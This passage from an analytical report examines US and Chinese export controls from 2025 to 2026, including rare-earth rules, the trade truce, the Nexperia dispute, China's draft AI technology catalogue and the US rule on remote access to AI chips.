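The refusals for military users fit this explanation, because a control that stops at China's border cannot prevent a foreign company from turning Chinese dysprosium into missile parts. Diversion explains less well why MOFCOM singled out advanced chips, most of which go into civilian products. The timing also suggests retaliation. In remarks published after the US response, MOFCOM complained that Washington had introduced a string of new restrictions in just 20 days, including the Affiliates Rule.

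President Donald Trump called the controls "hostile" and threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on "any and all critical software". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called them "an economic declaration of war against the US". A White House official complained that China had announced them without notice, in an apparent effort to control the world's technology supply chains. MOFCOM replied that it had notified "relevant countries and regions" in advance but did not name them.

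MOFCOM accused the United States of a double standard, pointing out that the American control list has more than 3,000 items and the Chinese one about 900, and that the lowest American de minimis threshold is 0%. The number of items is a poor measure of what a list covers, since a single entry in the No. 61 annex covers every part that contains a listed magnet. The point about the threshold is stronger, because although the American 0% threshold applies only to certain goods, such as products with military parts, the Chinese 0.1% threshold is also limited to certain goods. The American rule for Huawei has no value threshold.

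Other governments were more restrained. Germany's economy ministry called the controls a "great concern". Taiwan's economy ministry said the island bought its rare earths mainly from Europe, the United States and Japan, and that the ministry still had to assess the effect on chips. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan says its chip fabs are safe from China’s rare-earth crackdown* adds that the main danger to the industry is in magnets. Buying from Japan would not necessarily protect a Taiwanese plant, because a Japanese part with Chinese dysprosium in its magnets could also need a Chinese licence.

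MOFCOM was "certain" that the effect on supply chains would be very limited, but the IEA calculates that full implementation would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $3 trillion in the car industry. The IEA's figure is the total value of the goods that depend on these materials, not a forecast of losses. Losses would be far lower if MOFCOM kept its promise to approve compliant civilian exports and did so quickly.

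The April controls are the best available guide. Under them, MOFCOM did grant licences, but only after some factories had stopped work. No. 61 would add applications from foreign companies worldwide to those from Chinese exporters. MOFCOM has begun to ease the burden on the exporters. In December 2025, eight months after the April controls began, it confirmed that it had approved some general licences for rare earths (MOFCOM, 2025).

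## The paired suspension of the Chinese and US rules

In November 2025, as part of a wider trade truce, the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule and China's MOFCOM suspended Announcement No. 61. Both governments have since extended the suspensions to 10 January 2027. The Affiliates Rule had been in force for 42 days, and MOFCOM had issued its announcement only 29 days before suspending it. In the weeks before the truce, there was also a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, which stopped work at car plants outside Europe.

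| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September | BIS brings the Affiliates Rule into force |
| 30 September | The Dutch government takes powers over Nexperia |
| 4 October | China bans exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations |
| 9 October | MOFCOM issues Announcement No. 61 and five companion notices |
| 10 October | Trump threatens an extra 100% tariff from 1 November |
| 25–26 October | US and Chinese negotiators meet in Kuala Lumpur |
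| 30 October | Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Busan, South Korea |
| 7 November | MOFCOM suspends the six October notices |
| 10 November | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule |
| 19 November | The Dutch government suspends its order on Nexperia |

### What each side gave up

The negotiators settled most of the terms in Kuala Lumpur, and the presidents confirmed them in Busan. MOFCOM published its account on the day of the Busan meeting and set out the terms in pairs. The United States would suspend its 50% ownership rule for a year, and China would suspend its October export controls for a year. The main exchanges were:

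| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspends the Affiliates Rule | Suspends the six notices of 9 October |
| Shipping | Suspends port fees and other measures against Chinese shipping and shipbuilding | Suspends its countermeasures, including those against five subsidiaries of the Korean shipbuilder Hanwha Ocean |
| Tariffs | Halves a 20% tariff linked to fentanyl and keeps a further 24% suspended | Keeps its own 24% tariff suspended and retains 10% |

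Trump also dropped the threatened 100% tariff, and China promised to buy American soybeans.

The White House described the same deal mainly as a list of Chinese concessions. In its fact sheet of 1 November 2025, it said China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and called this the de facto removal of controls China had imposed since 2023. MOFCOM made no such claim. It has approved some general licences but still requires a licence for all of these materials, so the White House claimed much more than China has done.

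MOFCOM and the customs administration suspended Announcement No. 61 in a single-sentence document, *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025), which lists the six notices, suspends them until 10 November 2026 and gives no reason. For shipping, MOFCOM's *Decision on Suspending the Implementation of Countermeasures Against Five U.S.-Related Subsidiaries* (2025) begins by citing the US suspension of the shipping measures, which shows what China received in return. For export controls, the Chinese business magazine Caixin made the link between the two countries' suspensions. Its *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年* (2025) presents the BIS suspension as the United States keeping a promise made in Kuala Lumpur.

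The exchange returned both countries' export controls roughly to where they had been in late September. BIS suspended a rule that already bound exporters, while MOFCOM suspended one whose tests for foreign-made goods would not have taken effect for more than three weeks. China therefore traded away a rule that had so far done it little harm, although that rule would have affected far more of world industry than the Affiliates Rule did.

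### Nexperia

Nexperia makes cheap, simple chips, such as diodes and transistors, that cars use in large numbers. Its owner is Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2024. When the Affiliates Rule came into force, it extended the restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia.

The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked a Cold War law on the supply of essential goods, which let him block or reverse decisions by Nexperia's management. He cited serious failings in how the company was run and a risk that Europe would lose its technology. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive, and put nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator. Court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace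 Zhang to win an exemption from US restrictions. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure.

China responded on 4 October by barring Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished components. Nexperia makes many of its wafers (silicon discs that hold unfinished chips) in Germany and Britain, but sent most of them to the Chinese city of Dongguan for cutting, packaging and testing. The plant there handled about 70% of the company's shipments before the dispute, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Honda halted production at a Mexican plant in late October, and the European carmakers' association warned that some assembly lines were days from stopping.

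The Busan truce eased the shortage. On 1 November MOFCOM said it would exempt exports that met its conditions, and on 7 November the Dutch government said it expected deliveries to resume within days. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in place and the company remained split. The Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October, and the Chinese unit began looking for other suppliers before the end of the year. Yicai Global reports that the unit had rebuilt much of its supply chain inside China by September 2026.

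Nexperia is now suing Wingtech, Zhang and two of its own Chinese entities for $2 billion, alleging that they built a separate supply chain to compete with it. Wingtech rejects the claim, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). A Dutch court has also granted Nexperia an injunction protecting its intellectual property in the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

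On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in Chinese litigation, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refuses. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. The court-appointed officials are meanwhile sounding out investors for a stake in Nexperia. They deny Wingtech's claim that they proposed separating the Chinese operations from the rest of the group, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

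China could stop the chips with an ordinary export ban, without extraterritorial powers. German wafers came under Chinese control when they arrived in Dongguan, and customs officers could hold the finished chips at the border. The ban affected car plants in less than four weeks. The dispute also shows that ownership rules can hurt allies of the country that writes them. The US Affiliates Rule would have restricted a Dutch company because of its Chinese parent, and the Netherlands bore much of China's retaliation.

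### The extensions of November 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a two-month extension of the truce on 23 September 2026, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and before Xi's state visit to Washington. Bessent said they had discussed "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things", but did not promise to finish one by January. He also said China was buying enough soybeans but complained that it was buying too few other American farm products, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Beijing welcomed the extension as a source of stability for companies. The two governments had also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

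Both sides put the extension into law on 9 November. MOFCOM and the customs administration continued the pause on all six notices without a gap, from 11 November to 10 January, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that MOFCOM's short statement gave no other details.

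The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its own extension the same day without mentioning China or the truce. BIS did not consider the public comments it had received on the Affiliates Rule but said it would in future rulemaking. That suggests it may rewrite the rule instead of letting it return unchanged or abandoning it.

China renewed several other parts of the bargain for two months at the same time, including the suspension of measures against the Hanwha subsidiaries. MOFCOM attributed that suspension to the trade consensus with Washington in the order reprinted as *商务部：暂停2025年第6号公告的相关措施2个月* (2026). The partial suspension of Announcement No. 46, the 2024 ban on exports to the United States, lasts slightly longer, until 27 January. If the truce collapsed on 10 January, China would have to issue a new notice to resume refusing gallium and germanium licences for American civilian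 buyers before 27 January.

A tariff dispute could end the truce even if neither side wanted to reinstate its export rule. As part of the 2025 truce, the United States cut tariffs it had imposed under an emergency powers law, and courts have since ruled those tariffs invalid. When China's tariff commission extended its own tariff suspension on 9 November, it noted that Washington had repeatedly spoken of replacing the invalidated tariffs with tariffs under another law, Section 301. It said China would watch what the United States did and adjust its countermeasures accordingly.

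On 1 December, the Chinese and US suspensions were both still due to expire on 10 January. China and BIS can each let their own suspension lapse, so Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) is only half right to treat the short extension as "a reminder of who holds the switch", meaning China.

### What China never suspended

The truce left most of the Chinese system in place:

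- The April 2025 rules still require a licence to export seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, from China.
- The Export Control Law and the 2024 Regulation remain in force, including Article 49, so MOFCOM can issue a new rule on foreign-made goods without new legislation.
- The 2024 ban on supplying American military users and uses still applies.

MOFCOM also imposed its ban on Japan in January 2026, two months into the truce. China had promised the United States to suspend particular notices, which did not prevent it from using the same legal power against another country.

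A buyer can remain subject to controls after a rule is suspended. In April 2025 China put 16 American entities on its restricted list and banned exports of dual-use items to them. MOFCOM has also suspended that ban, but exporters must still apply for a licence, which the ministry will grant only if the application meets its requirements, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The suspension of No. 61 goes further, since a foreign company selling a foreign-made magnet now needs no Chinese licence under that notice.

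The United States kept the Entity List itself, its foreign direct product rules and its controls on AI chips in force. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed company can buy American goods more freely during the suspension, but its parent cannot.

### Planning for a suspended rule

The Affiliates Rule and the six Chinese notices will resume automatically when the suspensions end unless the governments act. No. 61's tests on foreign-made goods were originally due to start on 1 December 2025. That date has passed, and MOFCOM set no new one in its first suspension notice, so companies, which had almost eight weeks to prepare in 2025, could have no time to prepare in 2027.

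Suppose the Japanese maker of a $1,000 positioning unit signs a contract in December 2026 to deliver units to a Dutch customer on 1 February. The magnets in each unit contain $2 of Chinese dysprosium metal, which is above the 0.1% threshold. The sale is lawful without a Chinese licence when the company signs. If No. 61 returns on 11 January and the company applies for a licence that day, MOFCOM's 45 working days run until mid-March, and the Chinese New Year holiday pushes the deadline back further. To guard against this delay, the company can ship early, add a clause that excuses late delivery, or buy dysprosium elsewhere at a higher price, but each option has a drawback even if the rule never returns.

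The two-month extension contains about 42 working days, fewer than MOFCOM may take to review a single application. That is long enough for buyers to bring forward some orders but much too short to qualify a new magnet supplier.

Mengyun Qiu, a partner at the Chinese law firm AllBright, recommends that companies keep managing their supply chains as Announcements No. 61 and No. 62 require. Writing in Chambers Global Practice Guides' *International Trade* (2026), she calls the first year of suspension a "grace period" for tracing materials, checking who owns customers and revising contracts. She warns that the fines for unlicensed export could apply to violations abroad. She also treats applications for advanced chips and military-related AI research as generally refused, which is stricter than the case-by-case review in MOFCOM's text.

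Such preparation gives a suspended rule some of the effects of one in force. A company that asks every supplier where its dysprosium comes from gathers the information that the Chinese declaration would have required, and one that stops selling to a half-owned subsidiary of an Entity List company does what BIS wanted. But preparation can also weaken the rule. A manufacturer that uses the pause to remove Chinese dysprosium and Chinese processing technology from its magnets will not need a Chinese licence when the pause ends, though few can do this quickly while China dominates refining.

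Companies in countries outside the deal face the same uncertainty but have less influence over it. The Chinese pause covers exporters everywhere, so an Indian or German manufacturer benefits from it without giving anything in return. It could lose that benefit because of a dispute over American soybean sales.

### Bargaining counter or permanent instrument

On one reading, China wrote No. 61 to trade it for a suspension of the US Affiliates Rule, and succeeded. MOFCOM announced No. 61 ten days after the Affiliates Rule and suspended it before its main provisions took effect. Both measures include a 50% ownership rule. MOFCOM's summary of the talks paired the two suspensions, and both governments have since renewed them for the same two months. BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule even though it had adopted it on national security grounds.

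Nobody can tell how much No. 61 contributed to that concession, because American negotiators also wanted soybean sales, an end to the Nexperia shortage and a steadier supply of the materials that China had controlled since April. The April licensing had already closed car factories, while No. 61 was still a threat. No. 61 probably added a good deal to China's leverage, because it would have spread the April problems to foreign manufacturers' own exports.

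The other reading is that China has paused controls it means to keep. MOFCOM first proposed a value threshold for foreign-made goods in 2017, and the State Council created the legal power in 2024, a year before the Affiliates Rule. The October notices came with control codes, model declarations and an application procedure for foreign companies, and officials are unlikely to have drafted all of this from scratch in ten days. China then suspended the notices without repealing them, and used Article 49's power over Chinese-made goods against Japan during the truce. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under MOFCOM, told Global Times in November that the latest extension of the No. 46 suspension showed "goodwill and flexibility". He added that the controls primarily serve China's own development goals, including national security.

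China's decision to suspend its rules rather than repeal them is weaker evidence that it plans to keep them permanently than it first appears, since BIS did the same with the Affiliates Rule. A government that expects more bargaining has good reason to keep a rule as leverage, whether or not it ever wants to apply it.

China seems to treat its power to control foreign-made goods separately from No. 61, the rule it issued in October 2025. It spent years building that power and has offered no part of it in the talks, but it has treated the rule, with its 0.1% threshold and worldwide coverage, as negotiable. Some Chinese control on foreign-made goods will therefore probably return eventually, though foreign manufacturers have much less reason to assume that it will look like No. 61. If BIS permanently withdrew the Affiliates Rule and MOFCOM still refused to repeal No. 61, it would be hard to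 argue that No. 61 was simply a bargaining chip.

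## China's export controls on AI technology

China controls technology exports through a second system, which is older than the Export Control Law and was not part of the truce with Washington. In 2020 the government used it to gain a say over any sale of TikTok. On 16 October 2026, about three weeks after Bessent announced the truce extension, MOFCOM proposed applying it to 23 AI technologies, including large models.

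### The catalogue and TikTok's algorithm

MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology have kept a catalogue of sensitive technologies since 2001. Companies may not export a technology that the catalogue lists as prohibited, and they need a licence for one it lists as restricted, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. They can export other technologies freely, but must register the contract.

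The catalogue rests on the Foreign Trade Law and a 2001 regulation on technology trade. The regulation defines a technology export as a transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or cooperation, including the sale or licensing of a patent. A company exporting restricted technology needs a letter of intent from MOFCOM before it may negotiate in substance with a foreign buyer, so officials can stop a deal before the parties have agreed on a price. The company must also apply for a licence once it has signed the contract.

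In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business. Two weeks later, the two ministries added several technologies to the restricted list, including one for "personalised information push services based on data analysis". The phrase describes the algorithm that chooses which video a TikTok user sees next. ByteDance could still sell the American business, but it needed a licence to include the algorithm, and the app was worth much less without it.

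The listing still mattered five years later, after Congress had passed a law forcing a sale of TikTok. When negotiators reached an outline deal in September 2025, Chinese officials said they would review the export of TikTok's technology and the licensing of its intellectual property. Under the deal that closed in January 2026, ByteDance kept just under 20% of a new American joint venture, which retrains the algorithm on American users' data. China gained a veto over a sale in the United States by controlling the export of ByteDance's technology from China, without claiming any power over foreign-made goods.

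### What the October 2026 draft covers

Chinese regulators spent much of 2026 discussing how to keep AI technology in the country. According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, MOFCOM asked leading companies how to prevent Western buyers from acquiring China's technology and top start-ups. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had also discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. The draft is milder because it still lets foreigners use the models online.

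The proposal, MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026), would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. The main AI criteria below come from Rong's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) and *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

| Technology | Export prohibited | Licence required |
|---|---|---|
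| Large models | Trained on China's "core data" | Trained on "important data", or meeting any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
| AI agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that meet set scores for planning, teamwork or using tools |
| Chips and computing clusters | None | Design of AI chips; fast links between the chips or machines in a large cluster |
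| Hacking tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities |

A model's parameters are also called its weights. China's data security law has categories for "important data" and the more sensitive "core data". The data tests apply to models of any size, so a small medical model could need a licence because of the records its developer used.

The draft's tests for agents are unusually detailed. Planning technology is covered if it can break a task into a chain of at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of them. Teamwork technology is covered if it can run at least 60 agents at once, subject to limits on speed and consistency. For tool use, the thresholds are at least 200 outside tools and 90% accuracy in choosing among them. These percentages depend heavily on the test, and the same system could score 88% on one set of tasks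 and 92% on another. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is covered. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that their main remaining concern was whether clearer operating guidance would follow.

A different problem with the top-ten test is that a model's status can change while the model stays the same. A developer could need a licence in March but not in June if foreign rivals release better models in between.

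Rong applies the tests to four Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but it meets the top-ten test. Of the four, the draft would mainly constrain ERNIE, because Baidu has kept its weights private. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and the developers of the other three models have published their weights.

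MOFCOM says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country. Wendy Cutler, a former US trade negotiator, saw it as a sign that the truce was fragile and warned that Washington might retaliate, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November. The technical thresholds remain proposals, and the announcement sets no date for the final catalogue.

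### The duty to register

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register the export on a MOFCOM website. The exporter gives the names of both parties, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. Exporters must also register exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

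MOFCOM lists four situations that require it:

- transferring ownership of a technology to someone abroad, for example by selling a patent
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
- a change that makes a foreign party the owner or actual controller of technology in China
- any other situation that MOFCOM specifies by notice.

The announcement requires companies to register rather than obtain a licence, and it mentions neither an approval nor a waiting period. A company can therefore apparently still export technology on the proposed prohibited list once it has registered. But MOFCOM learns about the deal beforehand and could try to stop it under other laws.

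The third situation makes the duty much broader. Many Chinese start-ups belong to a holding company in the Cayman Islands. If an American fund buys control of the holding company, a foreigner gains control of the start-up's technology, even if all its engineers and files stay in Beijing. The buyer and seller could sign the contract in New York and still trigger a Chinese filing. According to China Money Network, Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at the firm BZW, told reporters that the duty goes beyond traditional technology transfers and could affect cross-border investments and company sales.

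### Open-source releases

The exemption for public technology covers models that developers have already released. It does not cover new releases, because the weights are still private when the developer decides to publish them. MOFCOM treats publication as an export but proposes an automatic licence, which it says officials would issue almost as soon as a company applies. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) makes the same distinction between past and future releases.

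In the first cases, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, released technology openly and licensed it for use abroad by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to Yuyuan Tantian. In late November, People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) reported that Moonshot had recently published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the world's largest open model. A model of that size is above the 2-trillion threshold, so the draft has not stopped Chinese companies from giving away their largest models.

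Even with an automatic licence, the government gains advance notice of a release, because the developer has to apply. Officials can intervene only before the release, since nobody can recall weights once they are published. They could later slow the process for a model that worried them, and MOFCOM can adjust the catalogue as technology changes.

The ministry proposes automatic licences for several other activities, including doing joint research and having chips made abroad. A Chinese designer would therefore need an automatic Chinese licence to send an AI chip's blueprint to TSMC. If the chip was powerful enough, TSMC would then need an American licence to send the finished product back.

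### A Chinese model hosted in Singapore

According to MOFCOM's spokesperson, the controls apply to Chinese AI companies' operations abroad only if restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. They cover installing a restricted model on foreign computers, but not letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send the model requests. The spokesperson also excluded software sold as an online service and small versions of a model that run on a user's own device.

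Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters and wants customers in Singapore:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers requests from servers in China | Not a technology export |
| Copies the private weights to its own cloud in Singapore | Export, probably with an automatic licence |
| Installs the private weights on a Singapore bank's servers | Export, with an ordinary licence |
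| Hosts weights that it has already published | Outside the controls |

*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews.com, distinguishes between using a model and moving the technology behind it, though a bank employee might notice no difference between the first three arrangements. The distinction makes sense for security because a user who sends questions to a server in Hangzhou never holds the weights, while a bank that has them on its own machines could copy or alter them.

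In practice, providing an API service abroad and exporting a model often overlap. A company may put servers in Singapore to give local customers faster answers, or because local regulators want data kept in the country. The API service is exempt, but the company needs a licence for the copy of the model that runs it. MOFCOM offers automatic licences for a company's own overseas cloud and other settings where it considers the risk fairly controllable. A Chinese company that rents machines from an American cloud provider in Singapore cannot be sure of getting one.

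The stated test does not cover a later move from Singapore to Malaysia, because the technology has already left China. MOFCOM could try to control that move through conditions in the original licence, but the draft contains no general re-export rule for AI models.

### A foreign company that fine-tunes Chinese weights

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, usually to adapt it to a particular job. It is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. Alibaba's Qwen team says developers have built more than 300,000 models on its open releases (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*).

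A German software company could download one of Alibaba's Qwen models, fine-tune it on engineering manuals and sell the result in France without Beijing's permission, even if almost all the product's value came from Alibaba's work. It would need no permission because the original weights were already public and the sale moves nothing out of China. For the same reasons, it could also sell the product to an American defence contractor without permission.

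The case is less clear if Alibaba gives the German company an unpublished model. Alibaba would need a licence to send the weights to Germany. MOFCOM says products made with a listed technology fall outside the catalogue, but its statement covered all three fields and applies more clearly to a solar panel than to an AI model. A fine-tuned model contains most of the original, so officials could treat it as the restricted technology itself. The German company's sale to France would still not be a transfer out of China. The main risk to the company is that Alibaba's licence or contract forbids resale.

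China has a commercial reason not to claim control over fine-tuned versions of Chinese models. Its companies have attracted foreign developers with cheap, capable models, and developers who feared that China might later require a licence could build on American models instead.

### Manus and start-ups that leave China

The hardest case is a company that moves its technology abroad and then sells itself. Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders, became well known in the spring of 2025 for an AI agent that could carry out long tasks on a computer. That summer it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore. In December the American company Meta announced that it would buy Manus. Rong puts the price at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion.

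Several Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks, part of China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again. By October it had raised $500 million (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

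China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus through its security review of foreign investment, not through the technology catalogue. The review covers investment in China, so officials must have treated the purchase of a Singapore-based company as an investment, at least indirectly, in a Chinese business. That is a bold reading, because Manus had already moved its headquarters and core staff. The argument for it is that Manus had developed its product in China, and that a government could never protect such technology if founders could escape review by relocating before a sale. Critics at Fudan University's development institute called this practice "bathing-style" expansion abroad, meaning that a company first washes off its Chinese origins.

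The draft catalogue would apply earlier, when technology leaves China. A start-up like Manus would need a licence to transfer its patents and code from a Beijing company to a Singapore one if its AI agent met the thresholds. Under the interim rules, it already has to register. A sale two years later would be harder to cover, because the third registration trigger applies to technology in China and the Singapore company might have none left there.

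The catalogue therefore lets officials stop the technology from leaving China, and the Manus decision suggests that they will use investment review if they miss that chance. A founder who wants to leave China must now also consider a third measure, a State Council regulation on outbound investment that took effect on 1 July 2026. Rong describes the regulation as controlling the movement of AI companies' people and shares, while the catalogue defines which technologies count as core national assets.

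### Whether China claims a foreign direct product rule for AI

The AI draft and the October 2025 rare-earth rules both concern Chinese technology, but different events trigger them:

| | Rare earths (Announcement No. 61) | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export Control Law and 2024 Regulation | Foreign Trade Law and technology trade regulation |
| Trigger | A listed item leaves a foreign country | Restricted technology leaves China or passes to foreign control |
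| Who applies | The foreign exporter | The exporter of the Chinese technology |
| Foreign products made with Chinese technology | Covered if listed | Outside the catalogue |
| Status | Suspended until 10 January 2027 | Draft, with registration already required |

Unlike the rare-earth rules, the AI draft has no equivalent of the American de minimis or foreign direct product rules. It sets no percentage of Chinese content above which a foreign model needs a licence, and a developer's use of Chinese methods, chips or software does not make the model subject to control.

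The United States included a foreign direct product rule for AI models in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS has since repealed. According to a news report republished by NetEase, the rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and applied to exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. A French company that trained such a model in France on chips made with American technology could have needed an American licence.

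MOFCOM chose the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but claimed much narrower jurisdiction. Its draft would cover a Chinese company that sent a model trained with that many operations to Paris, but not the French company if it trained such a model itself on Chinese chips, because that model would never have been in China.

China could later claim wider jurisdiction under Article 49 of the 2024 Regulation, since a powerful AI model could probably qualify as a dual-use item. MOFCOM would have to issue an announcement identifying the models and the Chinese technology behind them. It would also have to decide how to treat Chinese weights that foreign developers have already downloaded.

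## The November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips and China's response

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of American AI chips over the internet. A data centre in any country may now need a US licence to rent large amounts of AI computing power to a company headquartered in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as an interim final rule, so it is already binding, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. By contrast, China's draft AI controls of October 2026 would let foreigners keep using Chinese models over the internet. Beijing called the US rule long-arm jurisdiction. Two decrees that China's State Council issued in spring 2026 could also let Beijing punish a foreign data centre for obeying the rule.

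### Renting chips instead of buying them

Since 2023, sellers have needed a US licence to supply advanced AI chips to a Chinese company's data centre abroad. But a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to a developer in Shenzhen. The developer could send its code and data over the internet, train a model in Malaysia and download the weights.

This gap came from BIS's interpretation of its regulations. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that the regulations did not cover computing power provided through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. BIS treated an export as a movement of hardware, software or controlled technology, and a customer who only uses a remote computer receives none of these.

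The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that overseas data centres supply 25% of China's AI research computing power in 2026 and could supply a third in 2027. These figures come from a secondhand summary, AiSeek's *US issues China-risk warning to companies with business interests there* (2026). If they are roughly right, renting computing power abroad had become a major way around the chip controls.

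### What the rule requires of data centres

The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips to get a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. In BIS's regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable.

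The rule covers remote access by companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China and, for this purpose, Hong Kong. It also covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these places. The location of the data centre makes no difference. Indirect access is covered too, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid the rule by renting through a reseller in Singapore.

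Formally, BIS still controls the chip, not the rental service. The foreign direct product rule gives it jurisdiction over the chip wherever the chip is, and it now restricts who may use it. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers on a large scale after its chips have arrived, its owner or operator needs a licence for that change of use. As Morrison Foerster explains, this applies even to an operator that had no part in the original sale. The de minimis rule does not exempt a covered chip inside a foreign-made server, however small the chip's share of the server's value.

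*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows the 2009 opinion without overturning it. The rule does not stop a Malaysian company from renting ordinary computers to anyone in Shenzhen.

BIS made an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it does not think they pose the same threat. A Chinese video company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia to choose which clips its users see. But the same chips could train a language model overnight, and the data centre's operator may have no easy way to tell.

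BIS reviews licence applications case by case, without a general presumption of refusal. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

Morrison Foerster adds that BIS's rule contains several "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects with Chinese remote users. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions have reason to dispute any suggestion that they were already breaking the law.

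### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced for its chip controls in October 2023. TPP combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits in each number

The formula contains a 2 because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Nvidia's H200 performs about 495 trillion multiply-and-adds per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it is twice as fast at half the bit length, so the result is the same.

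A customer therefore passes the threshold with about 760 H200s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer and faster B200s. That is a small part of a modern AI data centre, but at a typical 40% of their maximum speed, 760 H200s would perform roughly 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision in a year. This is a tenth of the 10²⁶ operations at which China's draft catalogue would require an export licence for a large model.

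TPP measures the chips' capacity, not how long a customer uses them. A customer who rents 700 H200s for three years stays below the threshold, while one who rents 1,000 for a month exceeds it, even though the first gets about 25 times as much computing.

An operator must also add up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider keeping the computing power that serves Chinese customers separate from the rest. It is less clear whether an operator must add together the shares of unrelated Chinese customers, though a cautious operator would. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies".

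### Licences for five more countries

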